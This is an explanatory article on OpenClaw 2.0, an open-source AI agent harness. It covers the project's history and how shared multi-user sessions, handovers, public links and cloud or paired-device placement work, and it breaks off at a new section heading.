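# OpenClaw 2.0: shared cloud sessions and the move into companies

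## What is OpenClaw, and what did version 2.0 change?

OpenClaw is a free, open-source AI agent, meaning a language model that carries out tasks using tools such as a command line, a browser, files and messages. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published it in November 2025 as an assistant for one person. Version 2.0, released on 30 August 2026 as v2026.8.1, lets several people follow and direct the same task. It also lets the task run on a computer other than the one that hosts OpenClaw.

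OpenClaw is a harness, the software around a language model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. It does not contain a model itself. The user can choose one from OpenAI, Anthropic or another company, or run one on their own machine.

### One message, from chat app to finished task

*OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally*, OpenClaw's announcement of the release, gives an everyday example. Your brother sends an iMessage asking which iPad you bought for your father. Instead of searching your email for the receipt, you use Telegram to tell your "Claw" (the project's word for a person's own agent) that your brother has just written, and ask it to find the answer and send it to him.

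Your message first reaches the Gateway, the always-on process at the centre of OpenClaw. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, a single Gateway holds the connections to all the chat apps, and the browser app, the phone apps and any extra machines connect to it too. The Gateway also stores the credentials and settings. OpenClaw doesn't work when the Gateway is off, so freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* recommends a machine that stays on, noting that a laptop is enough for testing and a small rented server or an old desktop is suitable for daily use.

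The Gateway adds the message to a session. A session is one continuing conversation with the agent, together with its transcript and working files. The transcript records what the user wrote, what the model replied, which tools the agent used and what those tools returned. A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the harness has to supply the earlier conversation each time, along with the instructions and the list of available tools. When people say that an agent "knows" about a task, they mostly mean that the facts are in the transcript, the files, or notes that the harness has saved as memory.

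The model then outputs either text for the user or a request to use a tool. Here the first output would be a request to search the mailbox. OpenClaw runs the search, adds the result to the transcript and calls the model again. The next output might be a request to send your brother an iMessage with the name of the iPad. OpenClaw sends the message and calls the model once more, and a one-line confirmation appears in Telegram.

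You could have started or watched all this in the Control UI, OpenClaw's browser app. When a user sends a message there, the Gateway immediately acknowledges it and streams the response as it comes, according to OpenClaw's documentation. The browser only displays the work, so a second person could in principle open the same session in another browser and see the same thing. That is useful for a coding job that takes an afternoon, though it hardly matters for a question about an iPad.

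OpenClaw can also hand the loop of model calls and tool use to another company's harness, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, both made for programming. OpenClaw still handles the sessions, the chat connections and the rules about what the agent may do, according to *Why OpenClaw*, a page in its documentation about its architecture.

### From a weekend experiment to a foundation

Steinberger had spent 13 years building a PDF software company. The first version of his agent took him an hour, according to *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger?* (Roytburg, 2026). He published it as Warelay on 24 November 2025, and it went through two more names before Anthropic complained that "Clawdbot" was too close to its trademark Claude. Steinberger renamed it Moltbot on 27 January 2026, but he disliked how that sounded and changed it to OpenClaw three days later.

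By then it was spreading fast. In mid-February the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) described how the buyer of the $70 million domain AI.com was promoting an easy-to-use version of OpenClaw after a Super Bowl commercial. Willison suspected that the product did not exist yet, but found it remarkable that an open-source project had reached that level of hype so quickly. By April the project had 363,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub, according to the United Nations University's *From Laptop to Organization*, though stars are more like bookmarks than a count of users. Public interest peaked in March 2026 and had cooled off substantially by the end of August, according to Franzen (2026) in *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding*.

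On 14 February, Steinberger announced on his blog, steipete, that he was joining OpenAI and that OpenClaw would move to a foundation and stay open and independent. He wrote that he could see it becoming a huge company, but that this did not excite him. The OpenClaw Foundation is now an American non-profit with the project's first full-time staff. Dave Morin chairs it, according to AI Engineer, a site that profiles organisations in the field.

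No model company owns OpenClaw, and its permissive MIT licence lets anyone copy and change the code. But Steinberger "keeps making the calls, especially the technical ones", as OpenClaw put it when introducing the foundation. He also leads a team at OpenAI that works on shared product improvements, and OpenAI is one of the foundation's major donors. Users who distrust this arrangement can develop their own version of the code, but the licence doesn't give them a say in what the project builds next.

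### Where a design for one person ran out

The foundation's stated ideal is an AI that runs on your machine and "answers to you and you alone". Much of the software's design followed from that ideal. By default, the Gateway accepts connections only from programs on the same computer. According to OpenClaw's documentation from July 2026, shortly before version 2.0, the Control UI still identified users only by a display name and picture stored in the browser. Users who cleared the browser's data or switched browsers became anonymous again.

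UNU described OpenClaw as a system for exactly one user, which it considered right for a personal assistant but a security failure across an organisation. The project's own developers had begun to give their agents more of the programming, and ran into difficulty when they wanted to share a task with a colleague or hand it over.

Suppose an agent has spent three hours on a bug. It has read much of the code and tried two repairs that failed, and its user has corrected it twice. All of this is stored in one person's session. A colleague who takes over with their own agent starts from an empty transcript. They can see the code changes so far, but not the reasons for them or the failed attempts, so their agent may well try the same two repairs again. *Why OpenClaw* complains that agent-assisted work in general happens between one person and one terminal, while everyone else sees only the finished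 result.

Before version 2.0, two people who could reach the same Gateway could apparently already type into the same conversation. The July documentation mentioned "shared sessions", and the browser-stored names were meant to show who had written what in them. OpenClaw's statement in the release announcement that it had had no way to bring in another team member "without losing what the Claw already knew" is therefore probably a little too strong. But because each browser supplied its own name, the names were a poor basis for further features, such as deciding who owned a session or who could only read it.

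OpenClaw 2.0 can serve a team, but somebody has to configure it to do so. *Why OpenClaw*, as it stood in November 2026, still calls the default installation a trusted single-operator assistant.

### The release of 30 August 2026

OpenClaw credits version 2.0 to 933 contributors, 569 of them new to the project, and to over 16,000 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that maintainers review before merging. These pull requests made up roughly half of all those the project had ever merged.

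The project had published 106 releases in 230 days, about one every two days, and then published nothing for nearly seven weeks. OpenClaw says its team was growing and the volume of work had outgrown both the software's foundations and its release process, so it rebuilt the two together. The team had set out to simplify installation and improve the browser app, but found that doing those properly meant changing nearly everything else.

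The sixteen thousand changes show a very high volume of activity, but they are hard to compare with the same number from a project where people type the code themselves. Steinberger likes to call pull requests "prompt requests", which suggests that many contributors have an agent write the code. Reece (2026) quoted him in May as saying that the project constantly ran about 100 Codex agents in the cloud to review every pull request and reported issue.

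OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* release notes give a still higher figure, 17,675, which they define as "analyzed PRs and commits". A commit is a single recorded change to the code. Most commits arrive inside a pull request, but a maintainer can also add one directly. The notes list both kinds of change. Of the 27 improvements to the project's internal machinery, 16 have a pull request number and 11 have only the string of characters that identifies a commit. The 17,675 figure therefore probably combines the 16,000-odd pull requests with fewer than 1,700 direct commits. The notes for the following version, OpenClaw's *v2026.9.1*, count the two separately, with 1,186 pull requests and 28 direct commits. Of the 17,675 items, 6,364 mainly affect the people who build and maintain OpenClaw, which leaves 11,311 for everyone else.

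The first change an ordinary user sees is the setup. The installer now looks for AI access that the computer already has, such as a ChatGPT or Claude subscription, an access key or a model on the local disk. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* that the installer checks that the chosen option can answer a request before saving it. The user configures the rest by talking to the agent.

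The project also rebuilt the Control UI around conversations. Before starting a session, the user can choose the agent, the model, the working folder and the computer that will do the work, according to the web-interface pages of OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* notes. Each tool call appears in the conversation next to its result, and permission requests appear in the conversation they came from, so someone who joins late can see what the agent has done. OpenClaw reports that the app's startup time fell from about 1.6 seconds to 575 milliseconds, but Pogorelec pointed out that those times come from a simulated test against a mock Gateway.

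The least visible change is in storage. Version 2.0 moves sessions and transcripts from separate files into SQLite, a small database engine that runs inside the program and needs no server. Users can now snapshot, verify and restore OpenClaw's data with the same set of tools. Pogorelec warned that sessions created after the move do not appear if users return to an older version, and advised making a verified backup before upgrading. The warning was reasonable, because the first reactions collected in InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* included broken Gateways and lost automations as well as smooth upgrades.

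### "Multiplayer"

The project calls the new way of working "multiplayer", a word borrowed from video games, and used the term before the release. OpenClaw (2026) promised a discussion of "cloud-backed multiplayer workflows" in a question-and-answer session with Steinberger on 12 August, published in its series *The ClawCast*. The release announcement of 30 August described a "multiplayer experience" that the team was using to build OpenClaw itself.

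Steinberger then posted his best-known remark on X early on 31 August, which InfoQ quotes at length. He wrote that the team had set out two months earlier to "build OpenClaw with OpenClaw", and that everyone had gradually moved from a coding harness on their own computer to team.openclaw.ai, a shared agent that "knows what everyone's working on" and coordinates it. He called "multiplayer coding + infinite compute" a game changer and said local harnesses now felt like relics.

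The phrase "multiplayer AI coding", which people sometimes credit to him, is from Franzen's headline in the technology publication VentureBeat, published that evening. Only the word "multiplayer" is in quotation marks in the headline.

As evidence, the post shows that OpenClaw's developers use the feature for their daily work, and *Why OpenClaw* also describes development in shared sessions on the maintainers' team Gateway. Both accounts come from the project and neither includes a measurement, so they don't establish whether sharing an agent raises a team's output.

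### Who takes part, and where the work runs

The project's term "shared cloud sessions" combines two separate properties. A shared session is one that more than one signed-in person can see or act in. A cloud session runs its commands and file edits on a machine other than the Gateway's. That machine may be a cloud worker, which is rented and disposable, or a paired device, which is a computer the user already owns, such as an old Mac in the next room.

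People and machines can be added independently because everything passes through the Gateway. OpenClaw's *Gateway protocol* allows two kinds of connection. Operators are the people and programs that use the Gateway, and nodes are machines that offer it their abilities. A new colleague connects as an operator and a paired computer as a node, and the transcript stays with the Gateway in either case. The remote-machine section of OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* notes announces that work "no longer has to stay on the main machine", and nothing in that announcement requires a second person.

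A developer working alone can run a slow set of tests overnight on a rented machine without giving anyone else access to the session. Two colleagues can also take turns in a session that stays on the office computer where the Gateway runs. Mistaking a shared session for a cloud session matters most in this second case, because the agent's commands still run on the Gateway's machine after a colleague is invited. OpenClaw's sandbox, which restricts what those commands can reach, is off by default there.

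## How do several people work with the agent in one session?

Ana, Ben and Chen maintain an online shop and share one Gateway. A test of the shop's payment code has started failing. Ana starts a session to fix the problem, Ben proposes a change, and Chen takes over while Ana is away. Most of what they do works the same whether the agent's commands run on the Gateway's machine or somewhere else.

Each person signs in individually. People who reach a Gateway with the same token or password share one identity, name and picture, according to OpenClaw's *v2026.9.2* release notes from September 2026. If Ana and Ben shared an office password, the Gateway could not tell them apart, and most of what follows would not work.

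### Ana starts the session

Ana opens the Control UI, tells the agent that the payment test is failing, and asks it to find and fix the cause. The Gateway creates the session and starts recording its creator, owner and participants. OpenClaw's documentation page *Multi-user mode* (as of December 2026) defines these three records.

The creator is whoever started the session. The Gateway records the creator once and never changes that record, and the creator always controls sharing. The owner is the person or agent currently responsible for the session, like the assignee of a GitHub issue. The creator is the first owner, but anyone who has signed in, can see the session and has write permission can later assign it to someone else or take it on themselves.

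A session's participants are the people and agents whose messages it has accepted, including people who write from a connected chat app and other agents that make requests. People who only watch are not participants, nor is the session's own agent.

The Gateway normally records up to 32 participants per session. Once the list is full, those already on it can keep contributing. A session connected to a busy chat channel could reach this limit, and the list would then presumably omit some of the people who wrote. The Gateway also updates the list in the background to avoid delaying the agent. OpenClaw describes these updates as best effort, so the list is a good guide to who took part but may be incomplete.

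After her first message, Ana is the creator, owner and only participant. The agent gets her message in the usual way and starts reading the code.

Ana controls the sharing of this session because she started it from a signed-in browser. If she had sent the same request from Telegram, the Gateway would have recorded a Telegram sender as the creator. The Gateway does not treat that sender as Ana just because an ID matches, so she would not automatically get a creator's rights, and an administrator might have to manage the sharing for her. This caution is sensible because many chat apps let people choose their own names, but it will surprise people who think of the phone and the browser as two ways to reach the same assistant.

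In July 2026, OpenClaw's page on multi-user mode described only the creator and the live indicators of who was connected. Version 2.0 added an owner and participants, so a session can now pass to a new owner without losing the record of who created it. On a Gateway that only one person uses, the Control UI hides these details.

### Who can see the session and join in

Ana does not yet know whether the fault is in the test or in the payment code, and she wants to investigate before anyone comments, so she starts the session as a Draft. A Draft stays out of her colleagues' sidebars until she publishes it. Administrators still see it, marked with a faded ghost, so a Draft does not keep anything private from them.

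Three other settings let colleagues see a session. In a Shared session, they can send messages to the agent directly. In a Read-only session, they can follow the work but not direct it. In a Suggest session, they can propose a message, which the agent acts on only if someone accepts it. A colleague's role on the Gateway may allow less than the session's setting does.

According to the documentation, Draft determines whether colleagues come across a session at all. Some press reports describe it differently. TechSpot listed it among the kinds of access an administrator can give colleagues, which makes it sound like a level of participation between suggesting and taking part. Readers could conclude that Ben might prepare changes privately inside Ana's session. This description probably comes from the summary in OpenClaw's notes for version 2.0, which lists "work in a draft" alongside reading,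 suggesting and participating. The detailed change list in those notes refers to creating and publishing draft sessions, which fits the later documentation.

The same summary says "owners or administrators" control sharing, whereas the December documentation says the creator or an administrator does. The difference matters only once Chen replaces Ana, the creator, as owner. Chen could then control sharing according to the summary, but Ana still would according to the documentation.

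An agent can start further sessions for parts of a job, such as searching the payment provider's error logs. If the main session is a Draft at that moment, each new session also starts as a Draft and stays one until Ana publishes it separately, even if she has already published the main session. Until then, Ben could read the agent's conclusion in the main conversation but be unable to find the search it came from.

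She can also tighten the setting later. A colleague's browser may still briefly show the old options, until the page refreshes or the Gateway rejects an action the colleague attempts.

### Ben proposes a change

The agent reports that the test's expected payment date is one day earlier than the date the code returns, and offers to correct the expected date. Ana is not convinced, so she publishes the session with the Suggest setting and asks Ben to look at it.

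When Ben opens the session, his picture appears at the top of Ana's screen. OpenClaw's documentation from September describes a row of up to four pictures, with a count of any further viewers. The row disappears when the user is alone. The pictures show presence, meaning who is connected or watching at the moment, and each disappears when that person leaves. The owner's picture beside the session in the sidebar stays and only dims when the owner is offline, so Chen can see that the session is Ana's even after she has gone home.

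When Ben starts to type, Ana can watch his words appear in a paler version of his message bubble, labelled "Typing · not sent". The Gateway passes this text to the other people in the session but does not save it, and it never enters the transcript or the model's context. If Ben writes half a sentence and deletes it, Ana has seen it but the agent has not. These live previews shipped with version 2.0.

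On the page for starting a new session, OpenClaw prepares a title while the user is still writing if the chosen agent has a utility model, a small model for minor chores. According to OpenClaw's September documentation, this happens once the text has at least 12 characters and the user pauses for a second, and it sends up to the first 1,000 characters to the model's provider before the user submits anything. The main agent doesn't get this text, but someone who pastes in a customer's details and then decides not to submit them may already have sent them to another company.

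Ben knows the payment code and has a different explanation from the agent's. The code stores times in UTC, the international reference time, while the test uses the local time zone, so the two give different dates late in the evening. He suggests changing the test to use UTC and keeping the expected date. Ana accepts his suggestion.

The Gateway now treats the suggestion as Ana's turn. It runs with her access, shows her name and picture, and reaches the agent as a message from her. Only a small "Suggested by" label under the message credits Ben, and the agent can't tell that the time zones were his idea.

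This is nearly the reverse of how programmers usually share credit. When a maintainer merges somebody's pull request, the change usually keeps its author's name, and the maintainer is listed as the person who merged it. OpenClaw instead makes the person who accepts a suggestion its author. This is the right choice for permissions, because otherwise Ben could not usefully suggest anything beyond his own access. But it also means that accepting a suggestion deserves more care than agreeing with a comment. If Ana is an administrator and accepts Ben's suggestion, the agent acts on it with administrator access, so a suggestion that looked harmless coming from Ben may do more than his own access would allow.

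### Talking to each other in front of the agent

Ana will be away in the afternoon and wants Chen to take over. She can write to him in the session, where everything he needs is already on the screen. But every message in a session would normally go to the agent.

Mentions, added in v2026.9.2, let people in a shared session write to each other without prompting the agent. For example, Ana types @, picks Chen from the list that appears, and writes "can you finish this today?" Because the message begins with a person she picked from the list, OpenClaw treats it as meant for Chen. The Gateway adds it to the transcript and notifies him. The agent does not answer, start work or change what it is doing, but it reads the message as background on its next turn.

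A mention later in a message doesn't have this effect. If Ana writes "Run the payment test again. cc @Chen", the agent runs the test and Chen gets a notification. She can also start by mentioning Chen and then address the agent by name in the same message, and both will get their part.

It is easy to type "@Chen, can you finish this today?" without picking Chen from the list. His name is then ordinary text, so he isn't notified. The agent receives the question instead and may well take it as an instruction.

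In OpenClaw's September version, a person's list of received mentions disappeared whenever OpenClaw restarted or upgraded, and a mention never gave anyone access to a session. By December, the list survived restarts and kept up to 100 entries per person for up to seven days. On Gateways with suitably configured roles, a mention by the session's creator or an administrator can now also invite someone into the session. Mentions aren't private in either version, because the agent eventually reads them and so can anyone else who can read the session.

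Anyone with permission to send or suggest messages can also put an emoji reaction on a saved prompt or reply, according to OpenClaw's December documentation. Unlike unsent typing, reactions reach the agent, as short system lines at the start of its next turn. If Ben adds a thumbs-up, removes it and adds it again, the agent gets three lines, one for each change, in order.

However, a reaction never wakes or interrupts the agent. If Ben sees the agent about to edit the wrong file and puts a thumbs-down on its plan, the agent will edit the file and receive the thumbs-down afterwards. He needs to write a message or ask someone to stop the run instead.

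Presence is also visible outside the session. Anyone with read access to the Gateway can open a card showing how long Ben has been connected, the time zone his device reports, and when he last opened a session, typed or sent something. The card omits sessions the viewer isn't allowed to see. These cards would be poor evidence for a manager checking who is working, because reading does not count as activity. Ben could spend an hour going through the agent's changes and look idle the whole time.

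### Chen takes over

Before leaving, Ana opens the session's menu, chooses "Assign to…" and picks Chen. This works even though he is offline. The Gateway records Chen as the owner, and also that Ana made the change and when.

When Chen signs in, he can filter the sidebar by owner and find the session under his name. The "Involving me" filter would also show it, along with any session where he has written or been mentioned. He opens it, sees Ana's request, the agent's first explanation, Ben's suggestion and the latest test results, and can continue from there.

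If Chen doesn't want to read three hours of transcript, he can ask questions in a side chat, where a smaller model answers from the session's history and files. OpenClaw designed the side chat to work without entering or interrupting the main conversation, so he can ask "why did we rule out the expected date?" while the agent is still running tests. The answer is a model's summary, so for a decision about payment code he would do well to check the passage it refers to.

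OpenClaw describes this kind of handover as passing on work "with the context intact". That is a fair description of the agent's side, because the transcript and files stay where they are and a different person writes the next message. But the December documentation shows that Chen's new title as owner changes less than he might expect.

| | After Chen becomes the owner |
|---|---|
| Creator | Still Ana |
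| Owner shown in the sidebar and filters | Chen |
| Participants | The same people; Chen joins the list when he sends a message |
| Transcript and working files | No change |
| Sharing settings and public access | Still under the control of Ana or an administrator |
| Archiving and restoring the session | Still up to Ana or an administrator |
| Stopping the agent's work | Chen can do this as the owner, if he has access to the session |
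| Personal instructions | Chen's apply from now on, including when other people write |
| Account that pays for the model | No change |

Ana's session was on Suggest when she left, and becoming the owner does not give Chen any access he lacked before. If his role doesn't let him write to the agent in such a session, he is now responsible for work that he can only make suggestions about. He can't switch the session to Shared either, because Ana still controls that setting, so he would have to reach her or find an administrator. It therefore makes sense to open a session to the person who will continue it before assigning it to them. In the rest of the example, Ana has set the session to Shared.

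The row about personal instructions is the only one that changes what the agent receives. Each person can keep standing instructions for the agent, such as to make small changes and explain each one. Once Chen owns the session, OpenClaw uses his instructions in later turns, even when Ben is writing. If Ana types into her old session the next morning, the agent may behave a little differently from the day before, and nothing in the conversation will show her why. Her own identity and permissions still apply to her requests. OpenClaw warns people not to put secrets in these instructions, since other people's turns use them.

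Chen could have done most of this without becoming the owner, because anyone with permission can write the next message in a Shared session. The team can see from the assignment whom to ask about the session, which is useful when several people have worked in it. This depends on people keeping the assignment up to date.

### Showing the session to someone outside

Chen suspects that the payment provider changed its time format, and he wants one of the provider's engineers to read the session. The engineer has no account on the Gateway, so Chen can't use Shared, Read-only, Suggest or Draft, which apply only to people who sign in.

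A copied session link also works only for readers who sign in and have access to the session, as OpenClaw documented in September. A separate switch called Public access, added in a release after version 2.0, gives outsiders access. Only the session's creator or an administrator can turn it on, so Chen has to ask Ana even though the session is assigned to him.

Once she turns on public access, anyone with the session's normal link can read the conversation without signing in, but they can't write to the agent. They can also read anything added later, so the engineer could watch Ben and Chen discuss the provider's mistakes the following day. If one of them pasted the link into a public bug report last week, when it took strangers only to a sign-in page, it now opens the transcript.

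Strangers can now see more of a conversation than they once could. When the feature first appeared, OpenClaw published only the text and left out tools, reasoning, files, images and interactive elements. By December, public readers could also see images shared in the conversation, saved interactive elements and short summaries of the agent's tool use. OpenClaw still excluded tool results, the model's reasoning, file downloads and hidden messages. However, much of what a tool returns may appear in the agent's next reply. If the agent quotes a customer's name from a log file, public readers will see it.

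Ana can turn public access off again, and people who haven't signed in can then no longer open the page. She can't recall copies someone has already saved. For one engineer and one question, Chen might do better to copy the relevant passage into an email.

### When two people instruct the agent at once

So far Ana, Ben and Chen have taken turns. In a Shared session nothing obliges them to.

Suppose Chen asks the agent to make all of the shop's payment code use UTC. This begins a turn, which is everything the agent does between receiving a message and finishing its answer. A turn may include dozens of tool calls. A few minutes in, Ben opens the session, sees what is happening and writes, "Leave the refund code alone, I'm rewriting it."

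OpenClaw can handle Ben's message in several ways, and version 2.0 made steering the default in the Control UI. Steering adds a new message to the turn that is already running. The version 2.0 notes refer to steering at the boundaries between tool calls, so if the agent is running a long test, Ben's message generally waits until that call ends. For GPT-6 Astra, the September release added a faster way to steer on supported connections, which lets the user correct the work without waiting for the model to finish its current response.

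Each person can instead queue messages until the turn ends, either through their own browser's settings or, for a single message, with a keyboard shortcut. Ben's message then starts a new turn, but the agent may have rewritten the refund code by then. Gateways can also run in collect mode, which gathers the messages that arrive during a turn and passes them on as a single entry in the transcript.

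Steering works well in this example. The agent gets Ben's message in time, changes the payment code and leaves the refunds alone. If Ben had written "keep local time everywhere" instead, the agent would have had two contradictory instructions in one turn. Chen's ownership wouldn't resolve the conflict, because none of its documented effects gives the owner's messages priority. The model would have to resolve it, and might follow the later instruction, look for a compromise or ask.

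Suppose that a week later refunds are going out with the wrong date, and someone wants to know who told the agent to leave them out. The Control UI shows other people's messages with their name, picture and a colour of their own. When two or more people have written, the agent's replies carry a small "Replying to" marker. Exported copies of the conversation keep the sender labels. A reader can see Chen's request, then some work, then Ben's message, and figure out what happened.

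But the marker names the person whose message triggered the turn, so the final answer is marked as a reply to Chen, although Ben's message determined the part that went wrong. If the agent started another session during that turn, it would by default do so on behalf of whoever requested the running work, even if somebody else had since steered it. If the Gateway had collected several messages into one entry, the investigator would have less evidence. OpenClaw acknowledges that the transcript "cannot always represent each person's contribution as a separate turn". The July page, written before any of the new records existed, has the same sentence. Version 2.0 made it much easier to see who was present but did not remove this problem.

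The list of participants can't supply the missing information, because it shows that Ben and Chen both wrote to the session but not what each of them wrote. Git, which stores the code's history, may be no more specific. OpenClaw can credit participants as co-authors of a change, and does so by default for people whose GitHub accounts it has verified. A change to the payment code could correctly list three names without showing who wanted the refunds excluded.

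When evidence is missing, OpenClaw mostly leaves details blank, which is much better for someone reconstructing an incident than showing the wrong name. Older messages without a reliable identity keep their original text and label but get no profile picture, even if a real user probably wrote them. Upgrading to version 2.0 marks some dates of people's first and last messages as unknown, because earlier versions could have mixed up times from chat apps with those from signed-in users. The same release fixed a fault that had credited activity to the wrong participants.

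If Chen decides that the two instructions have made a mess and presses Stop on a run that began in somebody else's browser, the Gateway may also discard the messages waiting behind it so that they don't restart the agent, as OpenClaw documented in September. Ben may then need to resend his message. An administrator can also rewind the conversation to an earlier message, but this doesn't undo the agent's changes to files.

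The team can avoid most of these problems by agreeing on a way of working. If everyone queues their messages, each request usually gets its own turn and its own answer, though people have to wait. If Ben wants to try a different approach, he can fork the session, which copies the conversation up to a chosen point into a new one and leaves Chen's unchanged. The Suggest setting is the strictest option, because Ben's words reach the agent only after somebody has accepted them in their own name. This is slower and removes the freedom to message the agent directly that makes a shared session attractive, but it may be reasonable for payment code.

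In a Shared session, Ana's team can usually tell who started the work and who is responsible for it now, and can name most of the people who took part. The transcript doesn't always show who asked for a particular change, and the listed owner may not have written the instruction that caused the problem. A company that has to prove who authorised a change to its payment code should use other evidence, such as a named colleague's approval of the pull request before the code goes live.

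## Where does the work of a cloud session run?

Suppose Ana wants the agent to run the shop's full test suite after each change. The suite takes 40 minutes and slows down the office computer that hosts the Gateway, so she would rather run it on another machine. She can choose the machine from the Place menu in the Control UI when she starts a session.

OpenClaw calls the choice of where a cloud session's work runs the session's placement. As of December 2026, its documentation page *Cloud Sessions* lists each option's purpose and the permission a person needs to use it.

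| Placement | Best suited to | Cost of the machine | Permission needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Gateway's own machine (the default) | Everyday work | Nothing extra | Nothing extra |
| Paired device | Spare Macs, build machines and servers the team already owns | Power and upkeep, but no rent | Write |
| Cloud worker | Long jobs, sudden extra demand, keeping work off the team's own machines | Rent, plus storage for any saved images | Admin |

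The model normally costs the same in all three places, because the Gateway makes the model calls. According to OpenClaw, both kinds of remote machine shipped with version 2.0, but many of the details below come from documentation the project revised later in the year.

### A computer the team already owns

Chen has an old Mac that he no longer uses. He can pair it with the Gateway by running one command on it, with an option that lets it host sessions. The Mac opens the connection to the Gateway, so Chen doesn't have to make the Mac reachable from the internet.

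His colleagues can then use the Mac too, if their permissions allow it. OpenClaw warns that consent to host sessions is tied to the device rather than to its owner, and advises enabling hosting only on machines people would trust as shared equipment. By default, the agent's commands run directly on the Mac. Chen can have each OpenClaw session run in a container instead, which keeps the agent away from the rest of the disk, but a spare Mac is still a better choice than a laptop that holds personal files such as his tax returns.

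If the team has paired several computers, Ana can choose Auto so she doesn't have to check which ones are on and free. Each device has one worker slot per processor core unless its owner sets another number. For an OpenClaw session, the Gateway looks for the device with the least work relative to its capacity. If that device becomes unavailable before the Gateway starts preparing the workspace, it can try others, up to three in all.

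For Codex sessions set to Auto, the Gateway ranks the available devices by ID alone, because these sessions don't use worker slots. The menu's description of Auto as choosing the "least-busy device" is therefore wrong for Codex. A team that sends all its Codex work to Auto could overload one computer while another does nothing.

### Renting a machine for one session

OpenClaw rents cloud workers from providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Hetzner, using Crabbox, a separate open-source tool from the same project. Crabbox is free and adds no markup, according to its *Pricing and Costs*, so the team pays what the cloud provider charges. An administrator first saves a profile that sets the provider, the kind of machine and how long OpenClaw may keep it.

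Ana is an administrator, so she can pick a cloud profile. The project must also be in Git or start empty, because OpenClaw does not copy ordinary folders to cloud workers. She writes her first message, and the Gateway holds it until the machine is ready.

The Gateway first requests a lease from Crabbox, which Crabbox's *Concepts* defines as a reservation of a remote machine for a limited time. The lease ends when it reaches either its total lifetime, counted from the machine's creation, or its idle timeout, counted from the last activity. OpenClaw's *Cloud Workers* suggests a profile that allows four hours in total and 45 minutes idle. Each request has a fixed ID, so if the Gateway crashes just after requesting a machine, it can repeat the request without renting a second one.

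The machine then installs a copy of OpenClaw that the Gateway supplies. The copy is pinned to the exact version the Gateway is running, because the two programs exchange messages throughout the session and a version mismatch can break that communication. Version 2.0 included a fix for cloud sessions that failed because the two builds differed.

Next, the machine connects to the Gateway. In an early version of OpenClaw's *Cloud Workers*, the Gateway connected to the machine through an SSH tunnel, a kind of encrypted remote login, but version 2.0 stopped using that tunnel for worker turns. The machine now starts the connection, so it must be able to reach the Gateway from outside. By default, a Gateway accepts connections only from its own computer, and one set up that way needs a public web address in front of it before it can use cloud workers.

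The Gateway keeps a separate working copy of the code for the session, called a managed worktree. When it places the session, it sends the eligible files from this worktree to the machine, including changes that Ana hasn't published. It doesn't do this before every turn, so if Ben later adds a file to the Gateway's copy, the agent doesn't get it until somebody stops the worker and places the session again. OpenClaw's *v2026.9.3* notes list repository-backed cloud work among the additions after version 2.0. This feature lets the machine fetch the code from GitHub, so the Gateway doesn't need a checkout of the project.

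The Gateway sends Ana's message only after that. The worker runs the loop of model calls and tool use. For each model call, it sends the Gateway the request and the names of the provider and model. The Gateway adds the credentials and makes the call, so the provider's key never reaches the rented machine. According to OpenClaw, routing calls this way also keeps prompt caching working, because the provider receives one continuous stream of requests and can reuse its earlier processing of the conversation.

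In a cloud session, the agent's commands and file edits run on the rented machine. Web searches, memory lookups and outgoing chat messages still run on the Gateway, which is at the office.

When the turn ends, the Gateway reconciles the files, bringing the remote changes back into its own copy. It first saves the changes in Git so that a crash midway doesn't lose them. It then compares the agent's and the Gateway's versions of each file with the last version they had in common. If only the agent or only Ben has changed a file, the Gateway uses the changed version. If both have, it keeps Ben's version and applies the agent's other changes. The transcript lists the conflicting files, with commands for inspecting or taking the agent's version. Someone who misses that notice could believe the whole repair is in place when part of it is only in Git.

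When Ana is done with the machine, she chooses "Stop cloud worker…". The Gateway reconciles the files a final time and sends the provider a request to delete the machine. The ordinary Stop button in the chat only ends the agent's turn and leaves the machine running. Even after she stops the worker, the provider may keep charging until it confirms that the machine is gone. The session stays in her sidebar, and sending another message in it rents a replacement machine.

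All this can take several minutes the first time. OpenClaw's *Worker hibernation plan* (2026) records two tests on AWS in which the machine was ready after 221 and 311 seconds. That is a long wait for a quick question but tolerable before a 40-minute test suite.

### OpenClaw and Codex divide the work differently

The steps above apply when OpenClaw's own harness does the work, in a mode called worker-turn. Codex sessions use remote-exec, in which Codex stays on the Gateway and sends only its commands and file operations to the other machine. Both modes work on cloud workers and on paired devices.

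| | Worker-turn (OpenClaw) | Remote-exec (Codex) |
|---|---|---|
| Loop of model calls and tool use | Remote machine | Gateway |
| Commands and file edits | Remote machine | Remote machine |
| Calls to the model, with credentials | Gateway, at the worker's request | Gateway |
| Transcript | Gateway, from events the worker sends | Gateway, written directly |
| Changed files | Gateway reconciles them | Gateway reconciles them |

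Remote-exec needs extra approval. An administrator has to allow the command that starts Codex's program on the remote machine, and someone has to approve each launch or give a standing approval. A standing approval lasts at most 30 days and ends sooner if the Gateway restarts.

If the remote machine isn't available, a Codex operation fails. According to OpenClaw's *Dispatching a cloud session*, the operation never falls back to the Gateway's machine. This is inconvenient but right, because the team may have rented the remote machine to keep those commands off the office computer. Other harnesses can use a cloud worker only if they explicitly support one of the two modes.

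### What the remote machine receives

The transcript, the last reconciled files, the placement history and the model credentials stay with the Gateway wherever the work runs. As one optional exception, an administrator can configure paired devices to make their own model calls through a separate proxy.

The remote machine still receives the project's code and any attachments the agent needs. In worker-turn mode it also gets the list of tools the agent may use and a temporary credential for connecting to the Gateway. That credential lasts ten minutes, according to OpenClaw, and works only for a fixed list of operations, so a worker can't use it to act as an operator.

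By December, an OpenClaw worker could also receive the team's shared GitHub access token for the length of a turn, so the agent could publish code directly. In the early documentation, GitHub credentials stayed off the machine and the Gateway handled publishing. OpenClaw's *Cloud worker security model* says programs running under the worker's user account, including commands the agent left running in the background, can read the worker's files. If the agent installed a malicious package, the package could probably steal the token.

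Deleting the machine afterwards would not undo such a theft. An administrator can restrict which internet addresses the machine may contact, but has to do this through the cloud provider, because OpenClaw doesn't change the provider's firewall.

### Why a colleague can join from any browser

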